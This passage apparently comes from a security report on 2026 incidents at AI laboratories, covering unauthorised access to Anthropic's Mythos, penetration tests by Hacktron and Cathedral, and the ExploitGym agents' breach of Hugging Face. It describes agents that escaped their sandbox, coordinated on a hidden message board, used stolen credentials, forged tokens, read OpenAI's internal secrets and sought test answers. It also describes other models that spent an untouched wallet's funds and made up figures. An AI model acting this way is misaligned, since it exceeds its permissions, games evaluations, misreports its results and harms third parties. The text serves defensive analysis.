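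The "location" may have been a model name rather than a web address. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an executive at another company who said that the users got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". This is plausible because with many APIs, customers send all their requests to one address and name the model they want in each request. However, the executive did not claim to have investigated the case.

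Whichever it was, the same check should have blocked the request. Suppose a contractor's worker is assigned to evaluate an older model until 30 April. The server that runs the models should keep a record of the worker's name, that model and that date. When the worker's account requests Mythos, the server finds no record for it and refuses. Ideally, it returns the same error as for a model that doesn't exist, so the worker can't tell whether a guessed name is real, and alerts somebody if the account keeps trying.

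The laboratory has to run this check on its own servers. If only the vendor's website runs it, for instance by leaving Mythos off a menu, a worker who knows the address or the model's name can send a request directly.

Such a check is simple, but somebody has to add a record for every evaluator and every new model and remove it afterwards. A team in a hurry may prefer one broad permission that covers all models in testing. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot guessed that Anthropic had done this and that the worker's existing permission therefore covered Mythos as soon as it appeared. This is only a guess, but it would explain how the group got access to Mythos on the first day and to the other unreleased models.

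Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the case shows access controls to be "a policy, not an architecture". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* similarly warns against relying on vendor environments instead of technical controls. But access control can be a technical measure if a server enforces it on every request. The reported facts point to a missing or overly broad check, which Anthropic could fix while still using vendors.

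Watching for high spending would probably not have caught the group. Anthropic charged participants $125 per million output tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. If a simple website takes 15,000 words of code, generating ten websites a day for two weeks would have cost about $350 in output. Checking who was calling the model would have been more useful, because the programme had only about 50 organisations and Anthropic could have compared every account that used Mythos with a fairly short list of participants.

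### Using a model without holding its weights

The group only sent requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud provider controlled. To run Mythos themselves, the group's members would have needed the weight files, software to run them and many expensive chips.

A developer can cut off access to a model as long as the weights stay on its own systems. Anthropic did this on 12 June, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos model and a related one, Fable 5. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Anthropic disabled commercial access within hours, although some American partners kept theirs. Notices reproduced in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirm that Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, became unavailable and that Anthropic later restored it for a set of American organisations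 with the government's approval. A thief with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model throughout.

The developer can also record requests and block dangerous ones. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that automatically checks for misuse without storing their data. These controls work because every request passes through the developer's service. Someone who runs stolen weights on private machines can leave out the filters and logs, and retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

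These powers are useful only if the developer knows whom to stop. The group reportedly used Mythos for two weeks, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests (but doesn't prove) that it learned of the access from journalists. Once Anthropic knew, it could still act, whereas a company that learns of stolen weights after two weeks can try to find the thief but cannot disable the copy.

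### What the group could have done with access alone

Somebody with worse intentions could have spent those two weeks searching widely used software for unknown flaws, and would have kept any findings after losing access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the beginning of June. That is an average of about 200 each in roughly eight weeks, or 50 every two weeks. A few hobbyists would probably have found far fewer, since the partners had large security teams and were mostly searching code they knew well, but one exploitable flaw can be enough for a serious attack.

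Senator Mark Warner said the general in charge of the NSA told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This happened in an authorised test, according to International Business Times UK. The claim is second-hand, the NSA has not confirmed it, and the testers may have started with access that a criminal would lack. Still, the claim suggests that a stolen login could cause a lot of harm.

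An unauthorised user who gave Mythos a task on a live network could also cause a failure by accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that a very capable model with a difficult goal and some freedom to act may do things its users did not intend.

A competitor could have used the access for distillation or to learn what Anthropic planned to release next. An intruder could also have used Mythos to look for flaws in the software that protects a laboratory's weights. Model access would then be a step towards stealing a model, though the intruder would still have to get into the laboratory's network and copy the files out.

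Daring Fireball, a technology blog, asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies did not also have access if a group of enthusiasts did. There is no public evidence that they had, but the question is fair. A spy agency could bribe a contractor's employee or steal the employee's password, and IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques that the group reportedly used as "ordinary and well‑known". The blog also argued that either Anthropic had made a colossal mistake or Mythos was not as dangerous as the company claimed. The lack of known damage doesn't settle that, because even a dangerous model would do little harm if its users only wanted to build websites.

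## Two security tests in 2026: Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic

The enthusiasts who used Mythos Preview reportedly started with a contractor's working login. Later in 2026, two security startups got into leading laboratories' systems without such a login. In July, Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through its public help forum. Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software and told Anthropic in early October.

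Both startups reported their findings through the laboratories' bug bounty programmes, so they had a reason to describe what they did. This makes the cases easier to study than most thefts. But testers, unlike thieves, are supposed to stop early.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's customers help each other on a forum that the company Discourse hosts and runs on its own software. Members can log in with their OpenAI accounts. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), its researchers chose the forum because of that login, suspecting that anyone who controlled the forum could use it to get into OpenAI's other services.

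On 23 July Hacktron began examining how the forum handled uploaded images and found an outdated component with a serious flaw. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to try to turn the flaw into a reliable attack, but couldn't get past one of the server's standard defences. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and by the next morning Hacktron had a working attack.

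Hacktron controlled OpenAI's forum by about 6:00 UTC on 25 July. It sent OpenAI a report between 8:00 and 10:00. Between 13:30 and 15:30 it took over an employee's account, used it to reach the company's main internal code repository, and stopped. At 22:49 OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the fault on its side, roughly 14 hours after the first report. (Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, dates these events to June, but Hacktron's dates fit the release of Opus 5.)

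As proof, the researchers asked the employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change that other engineers can review before anyone merges it. Hacktron wrote that it chose this method to avoid reading any internal code. It also reported compromising several employees' ChatGPT accounts, though it described using only one to reach the repository.

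The work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery, including only a few hours of human labour. Hacktron spent under $3,000 on AI models over a two-month project in which three researchers also targeted Slack, Meta and other companies, so the OpenAI part presumably cost much less. OpenAI paid a bounty of $6,500.

### A forum login that also opened ChatGPT

When a member chooses "Sign in with OpenAI", the forum sends them to OpenAI's login server. After they log in, the server sends the forum a signed statement of who they are. Under OpenID Connect, a common standard for such logins, the statement also names the service it is meant for. If somebody copies a member's statement from the forum and presents it to ChatGPT, ChatGPT should reject it because it names the forum.

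In such a system, a thief who takes over the forum gets only what is on it, such as private messages and perhaps email addresses. At OpenAI, the thief could also have accessed Maria's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Hacktron blames a misconfiguration in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login work at many services. Anyone who logged in to the forum, customer or employee, was at risk, and the attack required nothing more from them.

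Press accounts differ on the details. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that the researchers took session tokens, which keep a user logged in, from the forum's database and used them to impersonate an employee. Deutscher describes the faulty system as the one that manages employees' accounts. Hacktron's account contradicts Deutscher's, because ordinary customers were exposed too. It neither confirms nor rules out the Tom's Hardware version, because it states that control of the forum was enough to take over active members' ChatGPT and Codex accounts but does not explain how the login tokens worked. The researchers may have reused a token that the forum already held, or used the forum to obtain a new one that ChatGPT would accept.

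Either way, a login for the forum gave access to much more than the forum. Hacktron stresses that breaking into any other service that used OpenAI's single sign-on, even one run by another company, would have led to the same accounts. The risk to each account therefore grew with the number of services, as the risk of a LLaMA leak grew with the number of recipients. With 40 such services and a 1% yearly chance of a break-in at each (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one break-in in a year would be about 33%.

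A security team that ranks systems by what they contain would put a help forum near the bottom. OpenAI had excluded the forum from its bug bounty programme, and it said the $6,500 was for the fault on its own side, not for the actions against Discourse. The exclusion is understandable because the forum's servers belong to another company, but it also meant outside researchers were not supposed to test a system through which an attacker could get into employees' accounts.

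Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that an AI model helped with the attack on the forum but the single sign-on fault led to the code, which headlines about Claude missed. The order of the repairs supports him. OpenAI fixed its side on Saturday night, while Discourse had a fix ready only on Monday. In between, an intruder might still have broken into the forum but should no longer have been able to get from there into ChatGPT.

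The AI model still matters, because it makes minor services easier to break into. Hacktron reports that Opus 5 solved within hours a problem that Opus 4.8 had failed to solve over several sessions, and that adapting the attack to another company usually took a day or two. As far as Hacktron knows, Shopify was the only company it tested that noticed. If tools like these raised the yearly risk in the example from 1% to 5% per service, the chance of at least one break-in would rise from 33% to 87%. Limiting each token to one service becomes more useful as that chance rises.

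### What one Codex account can reach

An employee's ChatGPT account can give access to code as well as conversations, because Codex works through ChatGPT. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes how a user connects a GitHub account by authorising Codex on GitHub. The user can then point Codex at a repository and ask it to write code, answer questions or open a pull request.

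Hacktron therefore did not need the employee's GitHub password. It sent Codex a request, and Codex carried it out with the permission the employee had already granted. Multi-factor authentication on GitHub would not have stopped this, because it protects the login and Hacktron was not logging in to GitHub. Midnight Blizzard's OAuth applications at Microsoft also worked without a user login.

Users can also connect other services, and Hacktron lists GitHub, Slack and email among those it could in theory have reached. Each connection is reasonable by itself, since an engineer wants the agent to read the code, the discussion of it and the customer's message reporting the bug. But a thief who takes over one account can use every service connected to it, including those with much better security than the forum.

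OpenAI had already tightened one part of this arrangement after BeyondTrust, a security company, found a flaw in Codex that could have exposed users' GitHub tokens. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 22 January 2026 and limited the tokens' access eight days later. The tokens are also short-lived, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). But short-lived tokens are little help against an intruder who controls the whole account, because the intruder can give Codex another task and Codex will presumably get a fresh token to do it.

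*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports another way to take over a ChatGPT account. In October, researchers at the company Parameter found that they could do it with a shared conversation. The victim only had to open the link while logged in. The researchers confirmed that they could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October.

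Parameter's demonstration involved conversations, so it is weaker evidence about code than Hacktron's pull request. But it suggests that OpenAI can't rely on finding every route into its employees' accounts. If a thief finds another route, how much they get depends on which services the employee has connected.

### One repository for many projects

The repository that Hacktron reached is a monorepo, which holds the code for many projects. It contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to Wall Street Journal sources whom Deutscher cites. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* reports that a hacker stole secrets from OpenAI in 2023 by getting into an internal forum, and that some employees then questioned the company's security.

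Monorepos are popular because they make it easier to work on several projects at once, but they make permissions cruder. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a company can limit a GitHub application to certain repositories and decide whether it can write to them or only read them. But GitHub cannot let the application read only some of a repository's folders.

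A company with 200 projects may have an engineer who works on three of them. If each project has its own repository, the company can let the engineer's coding agent read only those three. In a monorepo the agent can read all 200 or none, so an agent with access will be over-privileged however careful the company is.

GitHub lets a company require particular people to approve a change, or require the code to pass certain tests, before anyone merges it. Hacktron opened a pull request but did not try to merge it, so its test provides no evidence about how well such rules work at OpenAI. These rules matter a great deal if an intruder wants to plant malicious code, but they do not stop an intruder from stealing research ideas, because that only requires reading.

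Coding agents also help an intruder read a codebase faster. Hacktron's pull request was number 1,186,742 in GitHub's running count of pull requests and issues in the repository, and a stranger could spend weeks finding the important parts of a codebase that busy. Codex can answer questions about it in plain English. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that these abilities can work against a company once someone compromises the agent or the identity it uses. He does not consider monorepos dangerous in themselves, but he thinks companies should separate code that needs truly different levels of protection.

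The repository is probably not where OpenAI keeps its weights. GitHub rejects ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, so storing two terabytes of weights that way would mean cutting them into 20,000 pieces. The code could still help a thief find the weights. Programs that train or run a model have to load its weights from somewhere, and their settings may reveal the location and the service account that can read it. Those settings should not include the secret itself, but the surveys of GitHub found that many companies leave secrets in their code. Hacktron didn't look for any in OpenAI's repository.

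### Into Anthropic through its business software

Cathedral is an AI company that works on offensive and defensive computer security for the US government and military. Former members of DOGE founded it in 2026. One founder, Marko Elez, had put an xAI key on GitHub in 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* and earlier reporting by KrebsOnSecurity.

Cathedral's first attempts to break into Anthropic failed, and accounts differ on what it changed next. TechRadar reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours. Inc. Russia and 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* both relay Anthropic's version, in which Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software directly, then switched to business products that Anthropic had bought from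 other companies.

Both versions may be accurate, but together they make the 12 hours less impressive. If Cathedral changed its target and its method at the same time, the agents may have succeeded because the new target was easier. The 12-hour figure comes from Cathedral's own report and excludes the preceding days.

The flaws were in programs that many companies use for sales and administration. Cathedral notified the suppliers, and nobody has published the products' names. According to Inc. Russia, which summarises a Washington Post article about Cathedral's report, the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

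Anthropic confirmed in drier terms that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. This is consistent with Cathedral's account, because a small number of systems can still contain sensitive material, as with Microsoft's "very small percentage" of mail accounts.

The press accounts attribute the entry to software flaws and don't mention a stolen password. But business programs of this kind often hold tokens for a company's other systems, for example to read a calendar or post in a chat channel, so a flaw in one product can give an attacker access to several systems. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He described connecting outside applications to corporate systems as a pressing problem for the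 whole industry and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored each one only after its supplier had confirmed the repair. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

### The dispute over what Cathedral found

Cathedral argues in its report that every company in America should take notice if weaknesses in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. The report circulated among government agencies. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind, as Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* also reported. The official also compared the importance of Anthropic's technology to that of nuclear weapons, according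 to Inc. Russia.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. It said the intruders had not reached its source code, model weights, customers' messages or Claude's answers. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both claims could be true, since a tester can copy very little data and still leave some of its actions out of its report.

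The official is probably right that a Chinese intelligence service could have done the same. Russian intelligence reached Microsoft's executive email with a guessed password, and several security researchers told The Independent that the Anthropic case was a basic failure in third-party software, not a sophisticated AI attack. A basic failure is still worrying because more people can exploit it.

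But the comparison with nuclear weapons goes well beyond the evidence. It might apply to the weights of a model like Mythos, but Cathedral reached salaries, sales records and Slack messages. The messages about advanced models are the most worrying, because they may reveal research ideas.

Cathedral had a lot to gain from an alarming story. The company was only months old, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion. At least three federal agencies had hired it, and the administration was working with it to simulate AI-related attacks, so the official who raised the concern worked for a government that was also Cathedral's customer. Anthropic had a reason to play the story down, because the news broke within hours of its filing for a stock market listing.

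OpenAI then hired Cathedral. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* reports that researchers from both companies will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences and check that the repairs work. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*.

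Hacktron also has a commercial interest. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang announced that Hacktron's researchers would work with OpenAI's engineers, giving priority to connections with third-party services. The announcement came after Hacktron's test, so it does not show that OpenAI influenced the findings. But both startups gained a laboratory as a partner partly by publicising a successful break-in.

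OpenAI also raised its bounties. TechRadar reports that payments for critical flaws will quadruple but that the announcement omitted exact amounts. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* puts the maximum for an exceptional flaw at $100,000, before bonuses. At four times the old rate, Hacktron would have received $26,000, though a thief might have made far more by selling access to OpenAI's code.

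### How much the tests reveal about weights

Hacktron proved that there was a path from a public forum to OpenAI's main code. The researchers chose to stop before reaching the weights, so the test provides almost no evidence about the remaining path. Hacktron would have published much the same account whether the weights were one easy step away or behind five more barriers. The test therefore does not show either that OpenAI's weights were nearly lost or that its inner defences held.

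Cathedral's failed attempts are slightly more informative, since its researchers did try to get in. But no public account specifies which of Anthropic's programs they attacked or whether any of those programs protected weights. The attempts also lasted only a few days. A team with, for example, a 10% chance of breaking in on each day it tried would still fail three days in a row 73% of the time (0.9³). A state-backed group can spend a month on one target, and with the same daily odds it would have about a 96% chance of getting in within 30 days.

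Anthropic's assurance that Cathedral did not reach any weights is more credible than the early assurances from Microsoft and Fireworks that later proved wrong. Anthropic had about three weeks to investigate, because Cathedral reported its findings in early October and the Washington Post published Anthropic's reply on 26 October. Cathedral also had a strong commercial reason to announce that it had reached weights or source code, but the press summaries of its report contain no such claim. The two companies disagree about a lot, so their apparent agreement on this point is some evidence that the assurance is correct.

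If Cathedral did not disclose everything it did, as Anthropic complains, Anthropic has to rely on its own records to determine what else Cathedral did. Its monitoring flagged only "some" of the activity before the report arrived. Investigators can find more later in the logs, but only if the systems recorded it, and many of these systems belonged to suppliers.

A test that didn't reach the weights also doesn't show that an attacker couldn't. An attacker like Midnight Blizzard with access to Anthropic's Slack would have searched the messages for passwords and keys, then tried each one, as that group did with the secrets in Microsoft's email. Nobody has reported that Cathedral did this. Whether it would have worked depends on whether Anthropic's staff had pasted credentials into chat that were valid on machines that hold weights.

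To find out whether testers could reach the weights, a laboratory would have to let them continue. It could give them an ordinary employee's account, put a worthless file of the same size next to the real weights, and see whether they could copy it out undetected. OpenAI's partnerships with Hacktron and Cathedral might make such a test possible, since outsiders will be working alongside its engineers. So far, the public descriptions mention finding flaws, testing connections and checking repairs, but not an attempt to reach the weights.

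## AI agents that used exposed credentials in 2026

Hacktron's researchers chose their targets and directed Claude towards them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, although nobody had told them to. They exploited software flaws and used credentials that people had left where anyone could find them. OpenAI has since disclosed several smaller cases in which its models used other people's credentials while looking up ordinary facts.

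### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems. The board connected roughly 1,200 agents, according to Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with METR. No model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

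The agents left their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Once they had internet access, they looked for the answers to their tasks instead of solving them. Several inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, might have the answers. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it.

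### Four accounts and an open sandbox

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They sent traffic through one account and stored data in another. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in. OpenAI did not name the services.

OpenAI's August report describes in more detail one account, which belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 9 July the agents found the user's login in a public archive of a website for sharing snippets of text. They uploaded their first file to the account 45 minutes later, and until 13 July they used it to store attack programs and credentials stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no sign that they got any further into the service. The agents had presented a valid credential, so the service's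 defences had not failed.

The agents also took over a system that required no credential. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had put an application for running CyberGym, another collection of hacking tasks, online. Willison records that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters the customer had "published an unauthenticated endpoint", an address where anybody on the internet could run code. The agents ran their first command there on 9 July and soon had full control of the customer's container, the isolated part of a machine in which the application ran.

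Modal's platform was not compromised, so the sandbox protected Modal's other customers. But the container could connect to the internet, which let the agents use it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. The container was probably a minor experiment that its owner didn't expect strangers to find, like the METR researcher's web app with the broken login check.

### From one server's settings to four code repositories

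On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that all of them gave write access and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. The agents might have managed without the tokens, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account, but using them meant the agents didn't have to register.

The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to trick the Hugging Face server that processed it. The server returned its environment variables, which contained secrets, as at Fireworks. These credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. The agents then used each credential to look for others. OpenAI's report describes the main ones.

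| Credential | Where the agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 users' tokens | A public dataset | Gained write access to the users' accounts |
| Hugging Face and cloud credentials | A server's environment variables | Retrieved more settings and credentials |
| A service account's token | A compromised server | Read a secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters |
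| Private network key | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Connected the Modal sandbox to the company's private network |
| Code repository key | Hugging Face's stored secrets | Got into the company's private code |
| Token-signing material | Hugging Face's production systems | Forged a token and downloaded a user's private 731-megabyte file |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters. They also collected database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging system and dozens of API keys for other companies' services.

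A stolen credential can also defeat network controls. Hugging Face restricted network access to its code repositories, which should have stopped an outsider who had only the code key. But the agents also had the private network key, because Hugging Face stored both keys in a place the agents had already reached.

### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and "several credentials". The company found no tampering with public models or datasets and checked that its published software was clean. Hugging Face later stated that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

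The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They changed the code in one and opened a draft pull request, but nobody merged it.

Neither company reports that the agents took any of the private models that other companies keep on Hugging Face. The forged token let the agents read one user's private data, and similar tokens might have let them read private models too, if Hugging Face keeps both in the same storage. Neither company discusses this possibility. The agents left other customers' files alone, but they were looking for test answers, so this is little evidence that they couldn't have reached those files. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A thief with the same access might have tried to take the models.

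Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It wanted to analyse the logs of these actions with leading commercial AI models, but the models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used an openly available model on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the credentials in the logs to another company.

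OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials it had found in the Organization 1 account. It then learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its role.

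### The secrets that agents read inside OpenAI

The agents had access to some of OpenAI's internal credentials and used them. OpenAI had given many research workloads a shared credential for Artifactory so that the agents in them could install software. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to turn this limited credential into an administrator credential, then created their own accounts. The on-call staff noticed unusual activity the next day but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after the agents had sent so much traffic to Artifactory that it stopped working.

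On 13 July, agents stole the key that the rebuilt Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Anyone with that key could create a new administrator token at any time. Six days later, agents running a different unreleased model found the key material and code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory that needed no login, where earlier agents had left them. The key still worked, so the new agents became administrators too.

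From there they got tokens for the service where OpenAI stored its secrets, and read 956 secrets. These included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also used the stolen access to change OpenAI's cloud network in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face break-in because it happened later and did not contribute to the break-in.

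The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets were read at 14:43. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. The alert was late against programs that could list and copy hundreds of secrets at once, though it might have been early enough against a person, who has to read and understand what they find.

OpenAI does not say in the technical report whether the agents could have reached its model weights. It writes that the activity had no impact on customer data, but gives no similar assurance about weights, which it mentions only in describing its response. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research models involved. It later moved those files to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing their keys. These steps show that copies had been available in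 research locations, but not that an agent could open them. An agent's programs normally run on different machines from the model that directs them, so leaving the sandbox doesn't automatically put an agent on a machine that holds its weights.

It is not publicly known which systems the 956 secrets opened. If even one worked on research storage, the agents may have been only a step or two from model weights, but if all were for the test environment, they may have been no closer than when they started. The review by METR and Redwood Research cannot settle this because it did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also complains that the public knows very little about this attack. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but OpenAI's report attributes no finding about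 weights to CrowdStrike.

### Exposed keys in ordinary research tasks

OpenAI's models had already used stolen keys in tasks that, unlike ExploitGym, were not about hacking. On 13 May an agent in a training run needed a missing protein database file, found somebody's exposed Hugging Face token and used it to search for the file. On 26 May agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face.

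In another case, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key and used it without permission, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which summarises OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that the model had searched public GitHub repositories for keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. The model still failed to get the figures, so it made some up.

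In June, OpenAI's models also got into Australian government websites during training and testing. OpenAI apologised for this and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered the activity in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until September, when it did so through a general email address.

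Two of the Australian cases involved publicly accessible credentials. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key for a health agency's reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. In New South Wales, a model used a public crime map that gives each visitor's browser a credential for requesting data. This is fine if the credential can fetch only the public map data, but this one also returned the application's settings, a record of its operational jobs, and logs, so it seems to have been over-privileged.

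At a third site, which publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, a model got into the non-public part of the system, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI reported that its models had not accessed individual medical or crime records in these cases. The incidents were not equally serious. OpenAI wrote that, depending on the agency's rules, the Victorian key may have given access only to information people were allowed to see.

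In mid-October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents from June, three of which it discovered only in August or September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that one model retrieved 24 years of hospital bed data from a government statistics website after the site had refused its request. OpenAI's title for the case mentions both bypassing the site's access controls and "retrieving server secrets".

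In another of the four cases, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and used the money in it to pay for something. OpenAI calls it a test wallet, but the funds were real. The model wrote in its reasoning log that anyone could steal the funds at any time, and later that they were "effectively abandoned". It used the wallet's apparent neglect as an excuse to spend the money, although a forgotten credential still has an owner.

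Training can encourage agents to use exposed credentials, because an agent that finds the right answer with somebody else's key may get the same score as one that finds it by permitted means, unless the grader also checks its method. In the hospital case, the automated grader accepted some of the model's answers and rejected others. OpenAI also found that models had received rewards during training for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

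### What changes when trying a key costs almost nothing

A credential in an old dataset or a forgotten text post used to be partly protected because a person had to find it, work out what it opened and decide it was worth trying. Agents can do all of this cheaply, so it becomes worthwhile to try credentials that a human thief would ignore. Suppose, as an invented example, that one stray credential in 500 opens something valuable. A person who spends ten minutes on each, at $60 an hour, will spend about $5,000 for every useful one. If an agent can do the same work for five cents a credential, the cost falls to $25.

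AI agents make less difference for the most obvious leaks, because criminals already search GitHub for keys with simple programs that are faster and cheaper than an agent and work without interpreting the key. Agents matter more when a credential needs interpretation, such as a password in a chat message, a login whose service isn't named next to it, or a key that works only from inside a private network. At Hugging Face, the agents combined several credentials of different kinds, which a simple scanner could not have done.

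The agents also shared the 14 tokens on the message board, so every agent that read it could use them. The agents that found OpenAI's signing key on 19 July benefited from work done six days earlier. Human attackers can share credentials too, but they are slower because they need time to read the messages and to sleep.

Trying everything makes an attacker easier to detect because it generates so much activity. The actions that Hugging Face recovered average about one every 22 seconds over four and a half days, and the agents' traffic had earlier brought down Artifactory. Midnight Blizzard was much less conspicuous at Microsoft and went unnoticed for weeks. Agents that test every key they find may also be easier to catch with decoys, and OpenAI is adding such tripwires. But a person directing agents could tell them to work slowly and try only promising keys, which would be slower but still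 save much of the effort.

Hiding a credential is therefore a weaker defence than it was, but revoking it is as effective as before, because an agent cannot get in with a revoked or expired token however many times it tries.

### Models tested with reduced safeguards

OpenAI ran these agents in conditions that made an attack more likely. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do. It let some agents work far longer than its products allow, and these agents were more likely to join the message board. It had trained the main research model to be very persistent, and gave it tasks that may have had no solution.

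After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised other systems during ExploitGym under different conditions. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and only on this test. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a company runs millions of tasks. The everyday cases also happened during training or internal testing, so they do not establish how often the models that customers use would use someone else's key. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

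A criminal can run an openly available model without such safeguards and, if the model is capable enough, order it to look for credentials. The July agents show what a strong model can do with exposed credentials when it has few restrictions, a situation closer to the criminal's than to an ordinary customer's.

The cases are weaker evidence about the risk to laboratories' model weights, because most of the targets were other organisations. Also, the agents that read OpenAI's 956 secrets did not have to break into the company first, as an outsider would, because OpenAI had started them inside its research environment.

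## Managing credentials on test, sandbox and contractor systems

Good credential management makes it likely that someone will revoke an exposed key before an intruder uses it, or that the key will expire if no one does. It also limits what an intruder can do with the key while it still works.

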